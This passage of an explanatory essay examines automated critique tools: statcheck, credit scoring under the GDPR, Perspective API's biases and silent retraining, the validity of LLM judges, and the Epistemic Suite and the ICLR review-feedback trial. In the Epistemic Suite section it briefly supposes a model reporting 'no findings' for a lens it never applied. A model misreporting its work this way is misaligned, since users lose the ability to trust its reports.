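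In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) replied that PubPeer emailed authors when a report appeared and that they could comment on it. He was rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck and would post new reports to correct the tool's mistakes. One bug, which confused two kinds of statistical test, had affected 151 of 50,845 papers, or 0.3%. He also mentioned a team that had found real errors in its paper thanks to a report that one member called a "great service".

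Neither reply fully answers the society's objection. The 0.3% covers a single bug and excludes the problem with corrected p-values, so it is not the program's false positive rate. And even if the program is accurate on average, that does little for an author whose paper was wrongly flagged. The society went too far in demanding that even scientific articles stop using statcheck, since the developers had tested it, but it was right to object to the order of events. Hartgerink could have sent the reports to authors first and published them a month later.

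Authors whom statcheck wrongly flagged could defend themselves much more easily than students whom a detector wrongly flagged, because anyone can repeat a statcheck calculation in a few minutes. An author can publicly show that a report is wrong on the page where it appears.

Since the beginning of 2017, PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. This arguably gives statcheck more power than the PubPeer postings did, because a publisher can hold up a paper. But authors see the results before the public does, and can presumably tell an editor if statcheck has misread a corrected p-value. Checking through a publisher also addresses the developers' worry about private letters, since authors have more reason to answer a publisher than a stranger.

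### Scores that someone else relies on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Turnitin similarly says that it provides information and universities make the decisions.

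The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case concerned a provision of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The provision applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically, but the court had to determine whether a score counted as a decision.

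The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion depends on the German court's description of what banks do. The same score could fall outside the rule if lenders gave it little weight.

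The Court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but the duty to explain automated decisions wouldn't apply to it. The Court placed that duty on SCHUFA by treating the score itself as a decision.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

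The same gap can arise outside credit scoring. A university knows a student's AI score but cannot explain it, while Turnitin has the model but says that the university decides. If the university draws strongly on the score, the student faces the same problem as the loan applicant. So would an author whose manuscript a journal rejected because of a citation checker's score. These cases are only analogies, because the ruling concerns credit scores. The provision also protects individuals against decisions about them, so it would not normally cover a label on a Wikipedia sentence.

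The test is harder to apply to tools that are usually right. If a bank follows a score in 95% of cases, its staff may be rubber-stamping it, or they may have looked at each application and agreed. The bank's records don't show which. To find out, someone would have to see what the staff do when the score is wrong, as Shaw and Nave did with their chatbot, but lenders can rarely identify those cases. This may not matter much for the legal question, since the applicant needs an explanation from SCHUFA either way.

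The test can also give different results within one institution. The Washington State instructors who brought cases based on the detector alone clearly drew strongly on it, but the hearing boards that threw those cases out did not.

### Checkers that set the standard

In universities, journals and banks, the tool assesses something a person has already done, such as writing an essay or applying for a loan. Developers can also use a critique tool earlier, to decide which texts an AI model learns from or to judge how well the finished model performs.

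The clearest example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. After its launch in 2017, newspapers and other websites adopted it to help manage readers' comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

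Researchers then found other uses for it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 50 of them, researchers used it to measure how people behave online. Another 29 used it to filter the text from which language models learn, and 61 to evaluate the models themselves. Some studies applied the toxicity score to hate speech or political incivility, which are different things. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the tool finds, and 1 is perfect.)

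Filtering and evaluation can reinforce each other when both use the same tool. A developer first runs the tool over the training text and discards what it flags. After training, the developer uses the tool again to score the model's answers to prompts. If the tool wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, filtering removes text in that dialect, and the model then scores higher for not using it. The good score is partly a result of the tool's mistake, but the developer can't see that from the score.

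Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. But Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much damage the whole loop has done. Their argument combines evidence of the tool's biases with a record of how developers used it, and they acknowledge that it shouldn't be read as an experimental result.

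Changes to the tool caused a separate problem. RealToxicityPrompts is a standard collection of about 100,000 text snippets, which its creators had scored with Perspective by September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same text in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained the model. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

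This also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to rank 37 language models by the share of their output that was toxic. It kept each model's original score, so it compared models scored by different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old outputs in April 2023, 13 models' scores and 24 positions in the ranking changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, so the models in the lower half must have been close together. Anyone who chose between two of them by rank was relying largely on noise.

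All four researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models led the HELM ranking, which is a reason for some caution. But those models barely moved after rescoring, and the researchers released their code and data. Rescoring also changed recent results. It cut the headline toxicity figure from 33.2% to 23.6% for a method of making models less toxic that had appeared only a few months earlier. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain so large a change.

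Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since people invent new slurs and the earlier versions had known biases. But it could have numbered the versions and kept the old ones available, so that researchers could tell whether a model had improved or Perspective had changed. Instead, it warned users that it could not notify them of every update.

Some researchers complained about this. The people whose writing the filters removed were in a much worse position. Students charged with misconduct know about the charge, and psychologists got an email from PubPeer, but someone whose blog post a developer dropped from a training collection because of its dialect will almost certainly never find out.

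Perspective still had some merits. It detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, though still poorly, and having a shared measure made studies easier to compare. Hartmann and colleagues also note that its failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own tests for bias. Less open competitors may be worse.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct support to users who need to move to a replacement. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the kind of check that Pozzobon and her colleagues made unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare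 a successor with a fixed record.

They want that successor to be independent of the systems it evaluates and every result to be labelled with the version that produced it. None of the alternatives they examined both records its versions and states clearly what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service offers a single "latest" model, which can change without users knowing. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after its tool is gone.

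## Measuring whether the checker is right

To find out whether a tool is right, someone has to compare its findings with answers that people have established another way. Numbered versions of Perspective would have let researchers see when its scores changed, but they would still have needed this comparison to find out whether any version measured toxicity.

Most of the recent evidence is about LLM judges, language models that grade or check the output of other models or people. Many critique tools are LLM judges with a retrieval system and a user interface attached, so they share the judges' errors.

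### A consistent judge can be useless

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilos is reliable but not valid. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, gives the equivalent example of an LLM judge that marks every response as compliant, which is consistent but misses every violation.

Dussert, an independent researcher, built software that uses small LLMs to check whether a chatbot's answers comply with European rules. To test these judges, she wrote 49 cases, each with a user's message and a chatbot's response. The cases cover transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation, and "prompt injection", in which someone slips the chatbot instructions it should not follow. For each case, the judge answers four yes-or-no questions. In one case, a chatbot tells a patient on blood thinners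 that ibuprofen is safe, and the judge should detect, among other things, that the response never suggests asking a doctor. A judge's score is the share of its answers that match Dussert's own, so random guessing would score about 50%.

Each of the four judges answered the questions in three different orders. On average, Microsoft's phi4-mini matched the most answers (69.1%) and mistral:7b the fewest (51.5%). But mistral:7b was the most consistent. It scored 51.5% in every order, while phi4-mini's score fell by 11 points in one of the new orders. In a separate test, mistral:7b's written reasons fitted its scores 92.7% of the time, the highest rate of the four. Someone who tested only for consistency would therefore have picked mistral:7b, even though it did only slightly better than chance.

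With so few cases, these percentages are rough. Dussert also wrote the questions and answers without help from legal experts. Her judges were small enough to run on a laptop, so the scores are weak evidence about larger models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges for validity more directly, by editing claims and checking whether the verdict changed. Some edits changed only formatting, tone or clause order, which a good judge should ignore. Other edits made the claim go further than its evidence. For example, if a geologist wrote that a method "may improve performance in this basin", an edit of this kind could replace "this basin" with "all basins" or delete "may". Three people checked which edits changed what a sentence claimed.

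The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. They detected about 44% of the edits that extended a claim to a new field and only 21% of those that removed a hedge. Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would have to catch this kind of overstatement.

The 31.9% depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoffs. They asked each judge for a graded score and chose cutoffs at which that judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. With more sensitive cutoffs, the judges would have caught more of the overclaims but also raised more false alarms.

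### What LLM judges miss

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM judges accept bad work. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling the feedback from five of those took about 200 hours of work.

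Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as a wrong correction or a comment on code that the student never wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was for the tool that checked 10,000 documents, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, but only about a third of its rejections are correct.

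This is the opposite of what happened in DeVerna's headline experiment, where ChatGPT was too harsh. LLMs can be too lenient or too harsh, so a tool's error rates on one task are a poor guide to its error rates on another.

The judges in Jain's study date from 2025 or earlier, but Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a similar weakness in newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. They used a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences, one supposedly acceptable and one not. Native speakers sometimes reject the official answer. For example, the test's creators labelled "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", but only half of the human raters agreed.

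Tang and Qu tested whether LLMs could find such doubtful labels. About 20 people had rated each of 348 English sentence pairs, and for 19 pairs no more than half the raters supported the official answer. When the LLMs picked the better sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47% on average.

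Both results are possible because nearly all of the labels are sound, so a judge can agree with most people on most pairs without finding a mistake. The single person did raise more false alarms than the LLMs, and with only 19 doubtful labels, the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% of the 112 doubtful labels and a single person caught 50%. When the LLMs rated each sentence separately instead of choosing between two, they caught more doubtful labels in both languages but wrongly flagged many more sound pairs.

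Fact-checking politicians is harder to score because the answer is often between true and false. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test, also led by DeVerna, of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating of each claim, using its six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside information, their macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the six labels) were about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but unevenly, and Google's models rarely found relevant sources.

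The scores rose sharply when the researchers gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. The best setup reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. This is useful for anyone who wants a tool to look up existing fact-checks, but it is weaker evidence that a model can check a new claim, because PolitiFact's articles explain its ratings and the summaries may have nearly revealed the answer. The low scores may also understate the models' usefulness, since a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact said "Mostly False" gets no credit, although a reader would have learned roughly the right thing.

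### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Taking a vote among several unreliable judges works well if they make different mistakes. If each of 14 judges missed 75% of invalid feedback and their errors were independent, all 14 would miss the same invalid item only about 2% of the time. In the study by Jain and colleagues, all 14 missed the same invalid item about 26% of the time.

Approval from all 14 judges is much weaker evidence that a piece of feedback is valid than 14 independent approvals would be. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But no voting rule can catch a mistake that every judge missed, unless it rejects everything.

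Models probably share mistakes because they learn from similar text, so a judge may overlook errors that it would have made itself. To test this, Tang and Qu gave their grammar pairs to ten other models. Among pairs whose official answer most people supported, the ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those an LLM judge had wrongly flagged than on those it had accepted. The gap was 13.4 points when Tang and Qu repeated the test in Dutch with a plan fixed in advance.

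This may be only partly because the flagged pairs were difficult for everyone. Pairs that a single person wrongly flagged were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points in the English and French data, but the gap was larger for every LLM judge in the main comparison. In Dutch, this difference was mostly too small to be sure of. The researchers suggest that similar training text may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

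Cleaning up a test by deleting whatever an LLM judge flags can inflate models' scores. Doing so raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random, because the judge had removed good questions that the models tended to get wrong. Their ranking barely changed, so the deletions would matter little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best.

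Shared mistakes matter more in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. If another GPT model wrote the clinical text, a high score may mean that the text is accurate or that both models make the same mistake. Only human experts or another independent check can tell these apart, and 13 of the studies involved no human experts.

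When two judges give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong, so a person who can check only a few cases should probably start with those where judges disagree.

### Correcting a pass rate

If someone has measured a judge's errors, we can correct for them. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's outputs, and we want to know how many are correct.

The formulas below count a correct output as "positive", as most work on LLM judges does. Sensitivity is therefore the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of faulty outputs that it rejects. (For the tool that checked 10,000 documents, a faulty document counted as positive, so the two terms have swapped places.)

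The judge passes most of the correct outputs and some of the faulty ones, so:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction is the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

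Suppose the judge passes 90% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, close to the typical figures for feedback on code. The true pass rate is then (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%. More than a quarter of the outputs are therefore faulty, although the judge rejected only a tenth.

The correction is so large because this judge passes 75% of faulty outputs. Its pass rate can only range from 75%, if every output is faulty, to 96%, if every output is correct. A pass rate of 90% is 15 points into that 21-point range.

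The squeezed scale also makes the answer very sensitive to small mistakes in the specificity:

| Specificity | Share of faulty outputs the judge passes | Estimated true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 77% |

A five-point error in either direction moves the result by six to nine points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends checking the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting any corrected pass rate. When it is 0.21, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes nearly five points in the corrected one. When it is 0, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts.

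To measure the specificity to within about five points either way, people would need to examine roughly 290 faulty outputs. If only 7.5% of outputs are faulty, as in Jain's study, they would have to label almost 4,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every new model would take much less work than measuring them again each time. Jain and colleagues did something like this. They assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model, estimated those rates from human labels for five models, and then predicted the share of valid feedback from a sixth. Their largest error was only 1.2 percentage points.

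Fiedler found a case where a judge's error rates on one model's answers did not carry over to another's. He used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other, so the judge could barely tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Anyone who wants to reuse a judge's error rates therefore has to label some of the new model's answers first to check that the rates still apply, which offsets part of the saving.

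### How much human work a judge can save

Developers use LLM judges mainly because human experts are slow and expensive. A sensible compromise is to have people label a small random sample, let the judge grade everything, and use the human labels to correct the judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

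If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge could reach 90% accuracy by passing every answer, so a judge with that accuracy may be worthless.

In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers out of 100, along with 10 right ones. Everything it passes is then correct, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining uncertainty is about 56% of what it was without the judge, so 560 human labels would give the same precision as 1,000 without it. As the model improves, the best possible saving in labels approaches half but never exceeds it. Dorner and colleagues found that real judges saved even less.

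A 40% cut in a labelling budget is still useful to a developer. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model it grades, as when a strong model checks a weak one. It matters most for the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but sometimes a model produced some of those labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how well LLM judges agreed with the scores for 54 folders of code. Human experts scored 15 of the folders, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the researchers acknowledge, most of their test therefore measured whether one model agreed with another.

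An answer key can also be too easy to match. Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that use only surface features, such as length, on five public sets of labels. In side-by-side comparisons, these programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge that scores 65% on such a test may have understood the answers, or it may be responding to their length.

Some answer keys are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and a model gets credit for a problem if its code passes automatic tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The research institute Epoch AI, which describes the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), now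 rates the benchmark as flawed.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose to audit. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The true share of flawed problems may be higher, because an audit of failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. A test that accepts a wrong solution makes a problem look solved, so this kind of audit is likely to miss it.

The failures were still a good place to start. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. If a model fails half of the problems, few of those failures come from errors in the key. But a model that solves every problem correctly will still be marked wrong on 5. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes will be errors in the key.

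Even in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, a test written by experts can contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, that fixed errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the hardest tier has 43 problems in the corrected set, down from 50. Most answer keys for critique tools have probably had far less scrutiny. Epoch deserves credit for checking its own work, and a company that sells a critique tool has less reason to do the same.

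### When people disagree

An answer key is easy to correct when everyone can agree on the right answer, but doctors often can't. In one study that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, clinicians' ratings of the same material agreed with each other at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and a panel of LLMs agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. The panel matched the clinicians about as closely as they matched each other, but with agreement this low, nobody can say whether the panel was right.

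Annotators often disagree because the instructions left a question unsettled. Chen and colleagues asked their three annotators whether a sentence claims more if it merely describes something in greater detail. In one batch of 46 edits, one annotator thought so 32 times and the other two almost never did. That annotator agreed with the others on most of the remaining material, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers left these edits out of their results, which was reasonable for a study, but a critique tool still has to label such sentences.

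Dussert kept a doubtful case in her test set, in which a user wants to stop therapy after seeing no progress in two years. The chatbot calls the frustration understandable, suggests talking to the therapist first, and adds that the user is free to stop at any time. Dussert labelled this reply as exploiting a vulnerable person, while noting that experts might disagree. Many readers would probably call it good advice, but a judge that rates it that way is marked wrong.

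More annotators would help with cases like these, but only if each applies a stable standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't. They studied nine practitioners who were using a tool to build automatic graders for LLM output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. They noticed kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and some reinterpreted their existing criteria.

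Refining the criteria while grading is a sensible way for people to learn what they want from a tool, but the first labels in a set may then follow a different standard from the last. Graders can reduce this problem by regrading the early items once their criteria have settled. If they don't, a tool that disagrees with the early labels may be applying the standard the graders ended up with.

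## Limits built into the tool

Someone who knows a tool's error rates can still give it too much power, so some designers try to limit the tool itself. They can instruct it not to give verdicts, deny it the access needed to make decisions, or add written warnings for users. Some of these limits are much easier to ignore than others.

### The Epistemic Suite

Matthew Kelly, who runs the consultancy Library Management Australia, proposed the Epistemic Suite in 2025. It is probably the most explicit attempt to design a critique tool with built-in limits. Kelly argues that any method powerful enough to expose failures of knowledge could become "a new source of epistemic domination". A reader who learns from the tool that a chatbot was overconfident may start to trust the tool just as blindly. In *Knowledge, Reading and Culture* (2026), Kelly makes a related argument to librarians that organising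 knowledge takes judgement, training and standards.

The Suite is a long set of written instructions rather than a program. A user pastes them into a conversation with an LLM and asks it to examine a passage, often one that the same LLM wrote. The instructions define twenty "lenses", most of which direct the model to look for one kind of problem.

| Group | What the lenses look for |
|---|---|
| Foundational (4) | Guesses stated as certainties; gaps between an organisation's ideals and its conduct; "everyone knows" claims that hide whose view they are; circular analysis by the Suite itself |
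| Culture and feeling (6) | Sources from only a few institutions; claims to be the sole judge of credibility; one culture's knowledge recast in another's terms; advice that ignores fatigue and other bodily limits; stories that are too neat; slogans that replace argument |
| Error and drift (5) | Typical AI errors, such as invented references; words whose meaning has shifted; deep conflicts between goals; apologies without change; signs that the analysis should change priorities or stop |
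| Governance (5) | Criticism that damages the working relationship; missing opposing views; criticism without consent; ideas presented as timeless; scientific authority stretched too far |

For each lens, the model must state its finding in one sentence, quote or point to the words that prompted it, give a reason, and rate the signal as none, weak, moderate or strong. The results take four forms: flags that mark possible problems, annotations that explain them, contradiction maps that set out conflicting claims or goals, and suspension logs that record why the analysis stopped. None is supposed to determine whether the passage is true.

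In one of Kelly's examples, an AI assistant answers a medical question by saying that the patient "will" experience some outcome. The lens for false certainty flags "will" and suggests replacing it with "may" or with a figure for how often the outcome occurs. The lens does not determine whether this patient will experience it.

The Suite doesn't always keep to this restraint. Suggesting the word "may" is a recommendation, though the instructions elsewhere tell the model not to recommend actions. The sample finding for invented references is worse, because it attaches the label "Fabricated Reference" to a source that is merely "unverifiable". A real book can be unverifiable if no copy is online, but the label gives readers the verdict that it was made up.

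Readers may also reach their own verdict, as some of DeVerna's participants seem to have done when ChatGPT answered "unsure". Anyone who designs a tool that doesn't judge whether claims are true should check what readers conclude when it gives no verdict.

### Restraining the lenses

One lens, the Recursive Reflexivity Engine, monitors the others. If several lenses raise the same issue without new evidence, it can flag them as having found only one problem, and can pause or veto them. This precaution is sensible because a single model runs all twenty lenses, so they probably share mistakes, as the 14 separate judges in Jain's study did. But the same model also runs the Recursive Reflexivity Engine, so it may well miss the same problems.

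The five governance lenses limit when criticism is appropriate, and they can conflict. Kelly mentions a case in which the Consent-Bound Critique Engine indicates that nobody agreed to the criticism, while the Historical Contextualization Engine indicates that the history makes it urgent.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to polish a speech for his town's anniversary, and his draft claims that the town has "moved past" the segregation of its schools. The historical lens is used to find phrases like this, which can make an unresolved issue seem settled. Under the consent lens, raising the issue is a problem because he asked for help with style and did not invite comments on his beliefs. Kelly's rules require the model to report the conflict without deciding which lens takes priority. A person then decides and declares the commitments behind the decision.

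In an ordinary chat, the person whose consent is needed is the one talking to the chatbot. Once he reads that it is holding back a criticism of his views on history, he has more or less heard the criticism. The procedure makes more sense when someone else, such as an editor, is using the Suite and can ask him whether he wants comments on the history. The consent lens allows an override only for imminent harm, such as a threat of violence, so the editor cannot skip this step just because she thinks the issue is important.

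### Knowing when to stop

Kelly treats stopping as a success. A suspension halts the analysis when continuing would mean claiming more than the evidence supports, for example because sources are missing or a contradiction is unresolved. The log must record the reason and what would allow the analysis to resume. Rephrasing the request doesn't lift a suspension, so a user who lacks a source has to find one.

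Kelly also has a rule against overuse. In each triage cycle, the user decides which findings deserve attention. When two consecutive cycles bring no material change in interpretation, the analysis has reached "saturation", and the user should narrow or suspend it. This would happen, for example, if the first cycle revealed an overconfident claim and the next two only restated it.

One of Kelly's sample prompts has a cruder version of this rule. The model applies three lenses in order and suspends the analysis if two in a row produce no signal or only a weak one, so the order matters a good deal. The prompt starts with typical AI errors, then covers false certainty, and ends with stories that are too neat. If a passage has real references and cautious wording, the model will stop before checking whether the story is too neat. A user who applied the same rule to all twenty lenses could miss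 much more. If each lens had an independent 30% chance of a moderate or strong finding, the analysis would stop after three or four lenses on average.

A suspension can therefore mean that the evidence ran out or that the lenses stopped producing new findings. A hurried reader may take either to mean that the passage is sound. A useful log would also list the lenses the model never applied.

It isn't entirely clear who suspends the analysis. Kelly stresses that the user does, but the training instructions also provide for "auto-suspension" after two unproductive cycles. Either way, someone has to judge whether an interpretation has changed "materially". Kelly defends leaving this to judgement because a formal rule would hide the judgement inside the software. That is a fair point, but it means two careful users could stop at different places.

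### The model's own word

The larger difficulty is that the model examines itself. Kelly warns that a model's claim to have applied a lens doesn't prove that it did, and tells users to look for specific quotations that are clearly linked to the findings. Users can check whether the quoted words appear in the passage, but a report of "no findings" gives them nothing to check, and a model can produce it whether it applied the lens carefully or skipped it.

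The strength ratings may not mean much either. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families reported moderate confidence in their correct answers and high confidence in answers they had made up. A randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen invented one only about 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These were ratings of factual answers, so the result may not carry over to the Suite's lenses. Still, a rule that stops the analysis after two weak signals needs some evidence that the model can tell weak signals from strong ones.

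Kelly has not supplied that evidence. The Suite is a conceptual proposal, published as a single-author preprint, and he reports no trial of it. He refers to "evidence from manual deployment" but doesn't give the number of passages, users or mistakes. He would judge the Suite by whether it makes hidden problems visible and slows people down before they reach a conclusion, rather than by its accuracy.

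Researchers could test that by showing people AI answers with the Suite's findings, with no findings, or with the results of a one-line request to list the answer's weaknesses. AI advice made Marcoccia's participants much less willing to say "I don't know". If the Suite works, it should raise the share of questions that people decline to answer, mainly on questions the AI got wrong. If the share rose just as much on questions the AI got right, the Suite would only have made people more hesitant. If the one-line request did equally well, the Suite's twenty lenses would be unnecessary.

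Kelly sets four minimum conditions for deployment. Users must record who activated the Suite and why, keep logs that others can inspect, be able to suspend the analysis, and give affected people a way to challenge it. But a challenge is only added as a note beside the finding. Neither the Suite nor its user rules on it, so an affected person can't get the finding reversed.

Kelly also expects some organisations to reduce the Suite to a "hallucination check" button and use it as a "credibility shield". The Suite can't prevent this, because anyone can paste in the fault-finding lenses without the ones that restrain them.

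### Narrow tools in peer review

Two AI conferences have used critique tools with limits that don't depend on a model following its instructions. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 11,603 submissions for 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that criticised the reviews of these papers. It flagged vague complaints for reviewers to make specific, pointed to passages that might already answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

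The agent could not edit a review, and it never saw the reviewer's scores. Its designers did not want it to contribute new criticisms of the paper. It commented on each review only once, and the reviewer was free to ignore the comment. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, so the paper's authors couldn't cite them as proof that a review was bad.

Two LLMs wrote suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review, and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system tried once more. After a second failure it posted nothing, which happened with 829 reviews. This is a modest form of the restraint that Kelly wants, but the software enforced it without anyone having to notice a problem.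 None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was correct, which was left to the fourth LLM.

Thakkar and colleagues tested the tool in a randomised trial of 44,831 reviews. They selected 22,467 for feedback and posted it on 18,946 of them. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough that the tool had no feedback to add.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but needed none, while keeping similar reviews in the control group. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, which is still about 13 points more than in the control group.

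Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, fewer than one in five. The estimate comes from Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same model that wrote the suggestions, although the researchers took steps to validate its counting. Two human researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice.

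The trial also measured whether a tool with no say over a paper's fate affected it anyway.

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors' reply | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the reply period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

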